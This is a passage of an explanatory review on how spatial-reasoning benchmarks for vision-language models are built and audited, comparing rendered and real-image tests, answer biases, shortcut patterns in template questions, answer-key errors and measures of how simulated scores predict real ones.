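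In the main experiment, the probe's training and test images show the same objects in the same environment, and only the layout and camera position are new. A high score means that a probe can read directions from the encoder's features in that setting, but not that the encoder represents "left" in a way that would work for any pair of objects anywhere. A probe could also rely on regularities in a particular map, such as its lighting or buildings.

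### Adding one difficulty at a time

In *Spatial457*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested complete VLMs on seven types of question at five levels of difficulty. They asked all seven types about the same set of 1,000 rendered images, which show vehicles against realistic outdoor backgrounds, so lower accuracy on one type than another is unlikely to come from harder pictures.

| Question type (level) | Example | Chance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, adjusted for chance | People |
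|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object (1) | What colour is the bus? | 33 | 74 | 62 | 90 |
| Several objects (2) | Is anything else the same colour as the bus? | 33 | 63 | 45 | 87 |
| Camera's viewpoint (3) | What is to the left of the motorbike? | 33 | 56 | 34 | 85 |
| Occlusion (4) | Does the bus hide part of the wagon? | 22 | 48 | 34 | 83 |
| Orientation (4) | What is parallel to the brown object? | 19 | 42 | 29 | 85 |
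| Collision (5) | Will the wagon hit the bus if it moves forward? | 21 | 38 | 22 | 82 |
| Object's viewpoint (5) | How many things are to the wagon's right? | 19 | 37 | 22 | 80 |

The adjusted column, (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance) as a percentage, corrects for guessing, which succeeds less often on the harder questions because they have more possible answers. GPT-4o's raw score is eight points lower on questions about occlusion than on questions about the camera's viewpoint, but its adjusted score is the same on both. The overall decline remains after the adjustment and is much steeper than the decline for people.

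To measure how much each added factor lowers accuracy, Wang, Ma and colleagues compare results on question types with and without it. They call the result the "relative performance dropping rate", although their published figures give the share of accuracy that remains. GPT-4o kept 87 per cent of its accuracy when questions also required 3D location and 77 per cent when they also required orientation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the reverse pattern, keeping 72 per cent with location and 85 per cent with orientation. Adding a factor also changes the wording of the questions, so these comparisons are less strict than comparing two clips that differ in one respect.

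These models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on some spatial questions. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), which uses a different set of questions, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about relative position and 72 per cent of those about rotation.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also looked for biases in the models' answers. This is difficult with photographs because the objects often face one main direction, as more than 70 per cent do in SUN-RGBD (indoor images) and nuScenes (driving scenes). A model that often answers "front" for such images could be biased or correct. In the rendered scenes, every direction was about equally common, yet GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "front" more often than anything else.

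They measured this unevenness with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the answers' frequencies divided by their mean. It is zero if a model gives every answer equally often. They then repeated the orientation questions on real SUN-RGBD images, with a red box around each object in question:

| Orientation answers | Unevenness, rendered | Unevenness, real | Accuracy on real images (per cent) |
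|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 | 39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.06 | 0.37 | 39 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 27 |
| People | 0.13 | 0.20 | 93 |

People were nearly always right on the real images and spread their answers fairly evenly, so the correct answers must have been fairly evenly spread too. The models' lopsided answers therefore reflected a bias in the models. The size of this bias on rendered scenes was a good guide to its size on real images for only two of the four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from having the most uneven answers on rendered scenes to the least uneven on real images.

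### Fresh scenes, balanced answers and large samples

Photographs and answers from a published test can end up in the data used to train later models, which may then recall answers instead of working them out. Researchers can use a generator to make new scenes after a model's release. *RoboGaze* (2026), a test of generated robot videos, argues that the models it tested can't have trained on some of its clips, because those clips are newer than the models. It acknowledges that models may have seen the public material on which its other clips are based. Later models may also have seen the published guide to labelling the clips.

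Newly made scenes lose this protection once researchers publish them. Kargin et al. and Benschop et al. have put their images or videos online, so future models could train on them. *DynaSolidGeo* (2025), a test of solid geometry, instead generates new versions of its problems. But new scenes from an old generator usually have the same objects and question templates, so a model trained on thousands of similar scenes may have an advantage without having seen the test. New photographs are also free of contamination, but they cost more to label.

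A model that ignores the picture is easier to spot when each answer is correct equally often. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) generated pairs of dot patterns and asked models how one pattern had moved relative to the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of rotation, although it had scored 89 and 94 per cent on two established spatial tests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 77 and 83 per cent overall, so the task is solvable. Smaller models, however, may struggle partly because the pictures are unfamiliar.

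Researchers can balance a set of photographs too, but they may have to discard most of it. EmbSpatial-Bench has 1,206 depth questions, and the farther object is lower in the picture in only 129 of them. A set in which the farther object is lower in half the questions could have at most 258 questions.

The argument for large samples is more mixed. Kargin and colleagues found that rankings of encoders were less stable when probes had few training images, which they give as a reason to use synthetic scenes. But a VLM can answer questions without a trained probe, so a smaller set may be enough to test it. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), halving the number of questions changed GPT-4o's average score from 18 to 21 per cent and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 86. A small test is enough to detect a gap that wide, but distinguishing two models a few points apart requires a much larger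 one.

A model's overall rank is also a poor predictor of whether it will solve a particular question. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested ten models, also on generated scenes. Of five questions examined individually, the two hardest were each solved by only one model, and those models ranked fourth and seventh overall.

Generating more questions helps less than the totals suggest if the questions resemble each other. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a standard correction for this. If *n* questions come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

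*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. On a large exam-style benchmark, this correction raised the number of questions needed to separate one pair of models from 432 to 13,621. The 80 walking clips made by Benschop and colleagues come from five settings, with 16 clips in each. If the correlation within a setting were 0.1, they would be worth only 32 independent clips. Rendering more clips in the same five settings could never bring that figure above 50, however many they made, but adding new settings could.

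## What is lost when a scene is rendered?

Rendered street scenes can differ from real ones in how they look, what they contain, which layouts researchers keep and what researchers ask about them. Better graphics can fix only the first of these differences, though critics often describe all four as a lack of realism.

*Appearance* covers light, surfaces and the effects of the camera. A phone photograph of the truck and the tree at dusk might have grain from the sensor, blur from an unsteady hand and glare on the windscreen. A rendered image has these only if someone adds them, but software can produce most of them. According to the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, researchers can already make fully controlled images that nobody can tell from photographs. A visual encoder may still process such an image differently from a photograph,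 because it can pick up regularities in texture that people don't notice.

*Content* means the objects in the scene. The generator FORG3D puts two objects on a flat surface. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) uses images that show 21 objects on average, 12 of them partly hidden. A better renderer would only make FORG3D's two objects look more realistic. To match the photographs, a generator would need more 3D models and rules for how people leave things lying about, such as a coat over a chair or a row of bins in front of a truck.

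*Selection* happens when the program discards scenes. SpaRRTa leaves out scenes where the truck is close to a diagonal from the tree, which removes a third of all directions, but people still need to talk about trucks in those positions. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time in the clear cases and 50 per cent near the diagonals would score 90 per cent on the benchmark, but its accuracy over all directions would be 77 per cent. Better graphics can't help, because the difficulty lies in the words "right" and "back". Researchers could instead keep the scenes near the diagonals and accept either answer.

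*Task* means the question and how researchers mark the answer. A question made from a template might be whether the truck is to the left or right of the tree, with only one answer accepted. Someone guiding a delivery driver might say "pull in behind the truck if there's room". That instruction combines direction, distance and size, and the driver could follow it correctly in several ways. More realistic graphics don't change this either, and neither do photographs if the questions still come from templates.

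### The case against synthetic tests

Wasi and colleagues argue that synthetic tests make models look better than they are, because tidy scenes make the questions easier and template wording lets models exploit regularities in the language. High scores, they say, hide failures that would appear in real settings. They also criticise some benchmarks made from photographs for relying on templates or yes-or-no questions.

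SpatiaLab, an alternative to rendered scenes, has 1,400 questions of 30 types. The researchers gathered the images by crawling the web, searching for particular scenes and taking photographs themselves, and made sure to include shadows, low contrast, glass and reflective surfaces. Engineering graduates wrote the questions by hand. Some are about direction or distance, while others ask what a mirror reflects, whether a tool is for left-handed people or whether a stack would fall if someone added another book.

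Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and an open-ended version. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the open-ended answers against a reference answer. On a sample of 240, it agreed with the majority of three human markers 88 per cent of the time. The table compares people with the best model in each format:

| Per cent correct | InternVL3.5-72B, multiple choice | People, multiple choice | GPT-5-mini, open-ended | People, open-ended |
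|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 66 | 92 | 50 | 70 |
| Depth and occlusion | 57 | 74 | 35 | 50 |
| Orientation | 53 | 92 | 37 | 70 |
| Size and scale | 49 | 89 | 42 | 65 |
| Navigation | 55 | 88 | 37 | 63 |
| 3D geometry | 50 | 94 | 45 | 74 |
| Overall | 55 | 88 | 41 | 65 |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The gap also can't show that synthetic tests mislead, because Wasi and colleagues didn't give the same models a rendered version of the same questions. SpatiaLab differs from a typical rendered test in appearance, content, selection and task, and any of these could cause a low score. The researchers also told question writers to choose complex images, avoid trivial questions and favour questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the test would probably be hard even if every image were synthetic.

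Their results suggest that the questions matter at least as much as the pictures. InternVL3.5-72B scored 84 per cent on plain questions about direction, such as what is to the left of a microwave. That figure seems to rest on only 43 questions, so it could be off by about 11 points either way, but it is far above the model's overall score of 55 per cent. Scene generators often produce this kind of question, and the model could usually answer it even from cluttered photographs. The answer format also had a large effect. With the same images, the model's score fell from 55 per cent on multiple choice to 23 per cent on open-ended questions.

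In the table, the gap between models and people is narrowest for depth and occlusion in both formats, because people find those questions hard too. The gap should be widest there if hidden objects were the main reason models fall short.

There is also little evidence that artificial images make a test easy. Wasi and colleagues list the best score on each of 13 earlier benchmarks, and none is above 72 per cent. On *Mind the Gap*, whose images they describe as AI-generated, the best score is 49 per cent, lower than the best on SpatiaLab. These scores don't establish which test is harder, because they come from different models and question formats. But they don't fit the claim that models have nearly mastered the older tests.

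SpatiaLab makes a stronger case about breadth. A model that can tell left from right may still not know whether someone can reach a desk without moving a chair. Kargin and colleagues accept that SpaRRTa has this limitation, since it doesn't cover distance, containment, support, occlusion or the direction an object faces. But scene generators can produce mirrors, shadows and stacks of books, and some researchers already use them to test models on occlusion and collisions. SpaRRTa is narrow because of the questions its designers chose, not because its scenes are rendered.

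### A defence built on Minecraft

In *LRR-Bench*, Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025) defend synthetic tests, and the images in their own tests are plainly not photographs. Five of their nine tasks use screenshots from Minecraft. In one, the camera moves between four screenshots, and the model has to say whether a description of the movements is correct. In another, the model sees two screenshots taken from different places and has to judge whether a sheep has moved.

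The answer to half of the questions is "yes" and to the other half "no", so Kong and colleagues adjust the scores for guessing. Accuracy of 50 per cent or less scores 0, and perfect accuracy scores 100. On camera movement, the best of 24 models, GPT-4o, scored 16 when answering directly, while human volunteers scored 85. GPT-4o's score means it got 58 per cent of 200 questions right. If all 24 models had guessed, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one doing that well.

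Kong and colleagues argue that such failures reveal a weakness that would also appear in the real world. Their argument runs as follows:

- Models recognise the objects in Minecraft, so the game's unusual look is not the main cause of failure.
- Objects and cameras in the game move and turn as they do in reality, so the spatial problem is the same.
- The failures are therefore spatial, and the scores are a valid indicator of spatial reasoning in the real world.

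The evidence for recognition comes from a control task, with reported scores from 96 to 100. Kong and colleagues describe the task in a few sentences and don't give its questions. Even a perfect score would prove little about the main tasks, because recognising a sheep is easier than telling which way it is facing. To tell its direction, the model has to find a white head on a blocky, coloured body in an image 512 pixels wide.

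Kong and colleagues list poor recognition of fine detail among the causes of failure, which weakens their own defence. They say that removing all the other objects from the scene improved most models' performance. But on the task of judging whether the sheep moved, only nine of the 24 models that answered directly improved, while ten got worse and five stayed the same. Ovis2-34B's score fell from 51 to 1. The other objects may have been useful landmarks, since the camera was moving too.

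The claim about geometry is easier to accept. When the camera slides sideways in Minecraft, nearby objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, as they would on a street. But a picture can show realistic geometry through unusual visual cues. A Minecraft tree is a stack of large cubes covered in coarse square patterns. A model that has learned from photographs how big trees are and how their leaves blur with distance might name the tree correctly but misjudge how far away it is.

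No task in LRR-Bench directly tests what is lost when a scene is rendered. In the depth task, models judge whether one object is in front of another, using pictures from the image-generation model Flux rather than Minecraft. The reference answers come from Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates depth. InternVL2.5-72B scored 90 on that task and 0 on camera movement in Minecraft. It may be able to read depth but not follow a moving camera, or it may be unable to read depth in Minecraft at all. Kong and colleagues defend the Flux images as realistic and the Minecraft scenes as geometrically consistent, but none of their tasks combines the two.

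Two of their results do support their conclusion. The volunteers did well on the same kind of screenshots, so the pictures contain enough information for people, though some of the volunteers may have known the game. InternVL2.5-72B scored 57 on camera rotation when it answered directly but only 4 when it had to reason first. Minecraft's appearance was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the drop. However, a camera that turns on the spot shifts near and far objects alike, so the score of 57 doesn't show that the model can judge depth.

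As a stricter control, researchers could ask models which of two sheep in a Minecraft scene is nearer. If models almost always got that right and still failed to track the camera's movement, the look of the game would be a much less likely explanation for the failure. To extend the conclusion to the real world, researchers would also need footage of the same camera movements in real places.

### Does a test have to resemble the world?

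Wasi and colleagues say that CLEVR, the early test with cubes and spheres, has limited "ecological validity". Psychologists have argued about this kind of criticism since the end of the nineteenth century. Holleman and colleagues describe a quarrel between Thorndike and Mills over experiments in which Thorndike put hungry cats in boxes and timed their escapes. Mills objected that cats couldn't behave naturally in small enclosures. Thorndike complained that Mills called the boxes "unnatural" without finding a specific fault with them.

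Holleman and colleagues complain that researchers who appeal to ecological validity today seldom define the term, and that whether something is natural or simple depends on who is judging. For instance, two objects on a bare surface are simple for a programmer to describe but may be unusual for a model trained on cluttered photographs.

They advise researchers to name the situation they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". Research on where people look when they are with others would name a situation such as baking a cake together or sitting in a waiting room. A spatial test might name a warehouse robot choosing the nearer of two crates, and specify the lighting, clutter and wording.

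The entry on ecological validity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science agrees that researchers misuse the concept, either as a "checkbox" for their own work or as a "cudgel" against other people's. But it supports keeping the concept as a way to assess separate aspects of a study, such as its setting, its stimuli and the responses it calls for. Separating appearance, content, selection and task is a similar way to assess rendered tests.

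A more radical reply is that many experiments don't need to resemble the real world. Mook argued in 1983 that researchers often don't intend to generalise from the laboratory to the world. They may want to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does, or to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory. For example, Min and colleagues showed with the corridor that a model was using height as a shortcut for distance. Few real corridors have objects on the ceiling, but the test only had to show that the shortcut exists. Measuring how often it causes mistakes in ordinary photographs would require testing the model on them.

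Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defended the use of artificial images in brain research. Scientists had found five important features of cells in the primary visual cortex that older models left out, all by using artificial patterns such as bars and gratings rather than natural images. So many things vary together in a natural image that it is hard to tell which of them made a cell respond. Rust and Movshon therefore proposed using artificial images to work out the mechanism and natural ones to test the resulting model. In the same journal issue, Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued for natural images, noting growing doubts that simple stimuli are enough to explain how vision works in real life.

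Rust and Movshon's division of labour suits synthetic scenes, since a generator can help establish why a model fails and photographs can show whether the explanation holds elsewhere. But a diagnostic test can only detect the faults it was designed to test for. A test without mirrors, for example, can't reveal that a model mistakes a reflected truck for a real one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, a researcher named Mitchell similarly worries that psychologists may have simplified their experiments so much that they have lost important variables.

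Using a score on synthetic scenes to predict performance outside the test requires further evidence. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which deals with experiments on aggression, treats generalisation as an empirical question that surface realism doesn't settle. Clinicians draw a similar distinction when they assess how patients will cope at home. According to *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, they can judge how closely a test resembles the demands of everyday life without collecting data, but they need data to find out whether it predicts how patients behave.

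### Models that have trained on synthetic images

A rendered test might also favour models that have seen many rendered images. Kargin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for SpaRRTa and cite VGGT, their best encoder, as a model that trained on synthetic data. They reply that such training can't be the whole explanation. DINO-v2, DINOv3 and MAE learned from natural images and are highly competitive, while encoders of the CroCo type, which learn by filling in one view of a scene from another, don't consistently beat them. The table gives average accuracy over the five environments with the multi-map probe:

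| Encoder | Training images | Egocentric | Allocentric |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT | Several 3D collections, some synthetic | 96 | 77 |
| DINO-v2 (large) | Natural images | 95 | 75 |
| DINOv3 | Natural images | 94 | 71 |
| MAE | Natural images | 93 | 71 |
| CroCo v2 | Several collections, including real scenes | 90 | 67 |
| CroCo | Rooms rendered in Habitat | 89 | 67 |

An encoder clearly doesn't need synthetic images to do well, but the reply doesn't address VGGT, the encoder that prompted the concern. The most useful comparison is with the large DINO-v2, because VGGT started as a copy of it. VGGT leads by one point on egocentric questions and two on allocentric ones, but trails by two on allocentric questions in the city. Any advantage from synthetic images is therefore probably small. It could still account for the whole lead, because VGGT's extra training added new images and 3D information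 at the same time.

Habitat's scanned rooms look little like a forest or a city in Unreal Engine, so CroCo's lower scores don't rule out an advantage for a model trained on Unreal scenes. Kong and colleagues tested three complete VLMs that they describe as using synthetic 3D data. When answering directly, none scored above 7 on any of the Minecraft tasks. Training on synthetic data evidently doesn't guarantee success, but a model trained on Minecraft screenshots might do better.

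Researchers could isolate the effect by training two copies of an encoder the same way, one on photographs and the other on renderings of similar scenes. If the copy trained on renderings did better on SpaRRTa but no better on photographs, its advantage would probably come from familiarity with rendered images.

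## Are tests made from real images a sound yardstick?

When researchers say that training on rendered scenes helps "in the real world", they usually mean that it raised a model's score on a benchmark made from photographs or videos. If a model can do well on that benchmark without looking at the pictures, or if some of the reference answers are wrong, a higher score is weak evidence that the model judges real space better. These faults also affect how well scores on rendered scenes predict scores on real images. If models rank differently on two tests made from real images, their ranking on rendered scenes can't match both.

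### Real rooms, generated questions

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a widely used video test. It has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces, such as homes, offices and factories. Its eight question types cover the number of objects, their size, the size of the room, the distance between two objects, which object is nearest, the direction of an object, the route from one place to another, and the order in which objects first appear.

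VSI-Bench shows real places, but a program produced all of its questions except the route questions, which people wrote. The program filled templates from labelled 3D scans of the rooms, the same kind of process a scene generator uses. The main difference is that VSI-Bench's record of the layout comes from a scan, which can miss things.

Yang and colleagues mark multiple-choice answers right or wrong. For numerical answers, they compare the error with ten limits, from 50 per cent of the true value down to 5 per cent, and the score is the share of limits that the error stays below. If a table is 5 metres from a door and the model's estimate is 5.6 metres, the error is 12 per cent. This is below eight of the ten limits, so the answer scores 80 per cent.

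People averaged 79 per cent on a sample of 400 questions. GPT-4o scored 34.0 per cent, the same as always giving the most frequent answer for each task. (The published task scores for that strategy actually average 35.5, so GPT-4o may have been slightly behind.) GPT-4o did better than the strategy on five of the eight tasks but much worse on counting (46 per cent against 62) and distance (5 against 32).

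GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models do much better. *Space-X* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 63 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, although each model received only ten frames per video. Some much smaller models score even higher after training on similar questions. One such model, from *Render to Reason* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), has about nine billion parameters and scored 75 per cent with 128 frames. The extra frames and patterns in the questions may each account for some of its lead.

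### Training on the test set

The usual check for such patterns is a *blind* test, in which a model answers the questions without the images. This shows what the model can already answer from the text, but not what it could learn to answer that way. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*. Their method has five steps:

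1. Divide the benchmark's questions at random into five groups.
2. Train a language model on the text and correct answers of four groups, without any images.
3. Test it on the fifth group. Repeat with a fresh copy of the model for each group, so that no copy answers a question it trained on.
4. Subtract the model's score before training. The difference is what it learned from patterns in the benchmark's text.
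5. Remove the questions that were easiest to answer blind, then repeat the process on the rest, because removing questions can create new patterns.

They applied the first four steps to five benchmarks, using the language model Qwen2-7B:

| Benchmark | Subject | Blind score before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Space in indoor videos | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
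| CV-Bench | Counting, position and depth in images | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | Mixed questions chosen to need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | General understanding of video | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | Exam-style questions with images | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

A blind test without training would have missed much of this. Before training, the model did about as badly on VSI-Bench as on MMStar, but its score then rose over three times as much on VSI-Bench. On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o answered 52 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without the images, but Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from the test's text, so GPT-4o was probably relying on general knowledge.

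More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. Objects of the same kind also tend to be similar in size. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 centimetres along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3 centimetres. Brown, Yang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model that relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. It scored 61 per cent on the size questions, compared with 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the videos.

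It's debatable whether knowing the size of a dishwasher is a shortcut. Yang and colleagues count knowledge of typical sizes as part of spatial reasoning, and someone planning a kitchen would use it too. But a model with that knowledge can answer correctly without measuring anything in the video. Brown, Yang and colleagues leave the benchmark's designers to decide whether to rewrite such questions, vary the sizes or accept the pattern.

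They also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, which keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions. They made it with hand-written filters for each type of question instead of the automatic removal in step 5. To test it, they fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but came from other rooms:

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
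|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +17.4 | +11.7 |

On the original test, fine-tuning raised the blind score almost as much as it raised the score with video. The fine-tuned model may still have used the video, but text patterns alone could explain most of its gain. The debiased version reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the blind gain is still two-thirds as large as the gain with video.

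Removing selected questions widened the gap between the fine-tuned model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. Automatic removal widened it to between 14 and 15 points.

Scores on the debiased version aren't directly comparable with those on the original, because the filters removed 86 per cent of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2 per cent of the easy ones. Brown, Yang and colleagues also didn't repeat their audit on the remaining questions.

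Researchers measuring training transfer should also run the trained model blind. Brown, Ray and colleagues trained models on simulated homes using VSI-Bench's question format, so the models could have learned some of the test's patterns along with spatial skills. The researchers report gains on both versions of the test. Some researchers avoid the problem by excluding models. *SpatialDuet* (2026) leaves one model's score of 91 per cent out of its CV-Bench comparison because that model had trained on questions made with similar templates.

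### Wrong labels and missing frames

Removing predictable questions doesn't correct errors in a test's answer key. In *ReVSI* (2026), Yiming Zhang and colleagues checked all of VSI-Bench's questions about counts, object sizes and room sizes, and found errors in each type. Some scans had missed objects that were plainly visible in the video, and the heights listed for some doors and windows were impossible. The frames a model receives may also leave out the object the question is about, as with simulated videos.

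ReVSI relabelled the objects in 381 scenes by hand and generated new questions from the new labels, with separate sets of questions and answers for 16, 32 and 64 frames and for the full video. On VSI-Bench, always answering "2" scores 62 per cent on counting, partly because that answer gets 40 per cent credit when the true number is 3. To make the answers less predictable, ReVSI has a wider spread of counts, fewer objects of standard size and no distances under a metre.

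The published averages for some models include the order of appearance, which ReVSI leaves out. The table therefore averages the seven tasks that both tests share:

| Model | VSI-Bench | ReVSI | Counting, VSI-Bench | Counting, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S-7B (fine-tuned on spatial questions) | 66 | 49 | 73 | 48 |
| VLM-3R-7B (fine-tuned on spatial questions) | 64 | 50 | 70 | 42 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 62 | 53 | 74 | 47 |
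| InternVL3.5-38B | 61 | 54 | 74 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57 | 61 | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 51 | 57 | 56 |

The two fine-tuned models rank first and second on VSI-Bench but last on ReVSI, while Gemini 3 Pro rises from fifth to first. Both tests use videos of real rooms, and ReVSI draws on the same three collections of scans as VSI-Bench, plus two others. A study of whether scores on synthetic scenes transfer to real images could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two tests it used.

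Some of the changes come from the scoring rule. All six models score higher on distance in ReVSI because an error of half a metre lowers the score less when the true distance is five metres than when it is one.

Fine-tuning still helped some models. On the shared tasks, VLM-3R beat the model it started from by 28 points on VSI-Bench and 19 points on ReVSI. But SpaceR, another fine-tuned model, gained more than five points on VSI-Bench and lost three on ReVSI. The model from Wu and colleagues that scored 75 per cent on VSI-Bench scored 54.5 per cent on ReVSI.

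Methods that calculate positions explicitly are more robust. *World As a Program* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the room in 3D and has a model write code to measure it. This method scored 66 per cent on ReVSI. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) describes a method that raised a model's score by four points on ReVSI and two on VSI-Bench without extra training.

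Yiming Zhang and colleagues also removed every frame that showed the object a question was about, then asked how many of that object there were. The right answer was always zero. People got every question right, GPT-5.2 got 74 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 62 per cent, but none of the six fine-tuned models got more than 8 per cent. The fine-tuned models clearly relied on what rooms usually contain. But VSI-Bench never asks about objects that aren't there, so models trained on similar questions may also have learned that "zero" is never the answer.

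InternVL3.5-38B scored 49 per cent on questions about object size when the videos were completely black, compared with 70 per cent on the real videos. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 69 per cent on the real videos and almost zero on the black ones. This shows that Qwen doesn't guess when the video is black, but it may still rely on typical sizes when the object is visible.

In *S-Mind*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal features for evidence that they combine several pictures into one scene. Using the features of Qwen3.5-4B, a probe located 61 per cent of the points in the first picture, but only 11 per cent of those in the other pictures when it had to place them in the same scene. Fine-tuning on spatial questions raised accuracy substantially, but raised the 11 per cent figure only to between 14 and 16 per cent. Scores on real images can therefore rise with little improvement in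 the ability that the questions are supposed to require.

### Right answers without the right object

VSI-Bench's templates account for some of these problems, but questions written by people can have shortcuts too. For *MultihopSpatial*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) had ten trained annotators write 4,500 multiple-choice questions about 3,563 photographs. Each question combines up to three conditions, for example by asking about the round cup on someone's right that is furthest away. The model must choose an answer and draw a box around the object.

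Under the stricter of two scores, an answer counts only if the overlap between the model's box and the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size fails if it is more than a third of its width too far to one side.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and box |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 58 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 47 | 37 |
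| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 3 |

Averaged over 37 models, 59 per cent of correct answers came without a correct box. Lee, Jang and colleagues take this as a sign of shortcuts, but there are other explanations. They note that GPT-5.2 and Claude have no built-in ability to mark locations in an image, so these models might find the cup and still draw the box badly. Turning on InternVL3.5-38B's reasoning mode barely changed its share of correct answers, from 41 to 42 per cent, but raised its stricter score from 10 to 27.

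Lucky guesses also raise scores, because each question has four options. A model that can solve a fifth of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores 40 per cent on average, and half of its correct answers are luck. The stricter score is useful for choosing a model to guide a robot arm, which has to reach the right cup, but as a measure of spatial reasoning it penalises some models for lacking a separate skill.

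### Do generated questions have fewer shortcuts?

The two benchmarks with the most learnable text patterns, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, both use template questions. When only the object's name changes between questions, a model can easily learn to answer "90 centimetres" whenever it sees "dishwasher". The other three benchmarks also differ in subject, so the comparison doesn't prove that templates cause the patterns. But if they do, rendered scenes with template questions have the same weakness.

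However, designers of a scene generator can balance the answers. They can put the bookcase in front of the books as often as behind them, or include rooms without chairs so that "zero" is sometimes the right answer.

A generator can also create patterns that real rooms don't have. If its library contains only one dishwasher, at a fixed size, a model can answer a question about the dishwasher's size exactly from the name alone. If every answer must be clear-cut, the program may keep only objects that are far apart, and a model can learn to avoid answers that place objects close together.

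Training on questions from a well-balanced generator can make a model look worse on an unbalanced real test. When Brown, Ray and colleagues trained a model only on simulated counting questions with open-ended answers, its counting score on VSI-Bench fell by 22 points. They suggest this happened because the simulated questions covered a wider range of objects. Another possible reason is that the model learned to answer "2" less often, which would lower its VSI-Bench score even if it counted no worse.

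Auditing a test's text can't reveal shortcuts in its images, such as judging an object's distance by its height in the image, whether those images are photographs or rendered scenes.

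## How can one measure whether simulated scores predict real ones?

Score transfer is measured by scoring several models in both simulation and reality, then calculating how well the two lists of scores agree. Robotics researchers have the most experience with such comparisons. They often test in simulation because real trials are slow and can damage the robot, so they need to know whether the results will hold in reality. They usually test a *policy*, a trained model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements.

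### Three measures of agreement

Suppose three models have these scores (invented, in per cent):

| Model | Real | Simulated | Real rank | Simulated rank | Largest real gap in a wrongly ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when real scores are plotted against simulated ones. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is a model's simulated score, *y*<sub>i</sub> its real score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, then

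*r* = Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − x̄)(*y*<sub>i</sub> − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − x̄)² × Σ(*y*<sub>i</sub> − ȳ)²].

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 967 / 1,027, or 0.94. It is high mainly because C is far behind on both tests. Choosing the model with the best simulated score would still mean picking B, even though A has the better real score.

The *Spearman rank correlation* applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the scores. Without ties it simplifies to

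ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sub>i</sub>² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. A and B each move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

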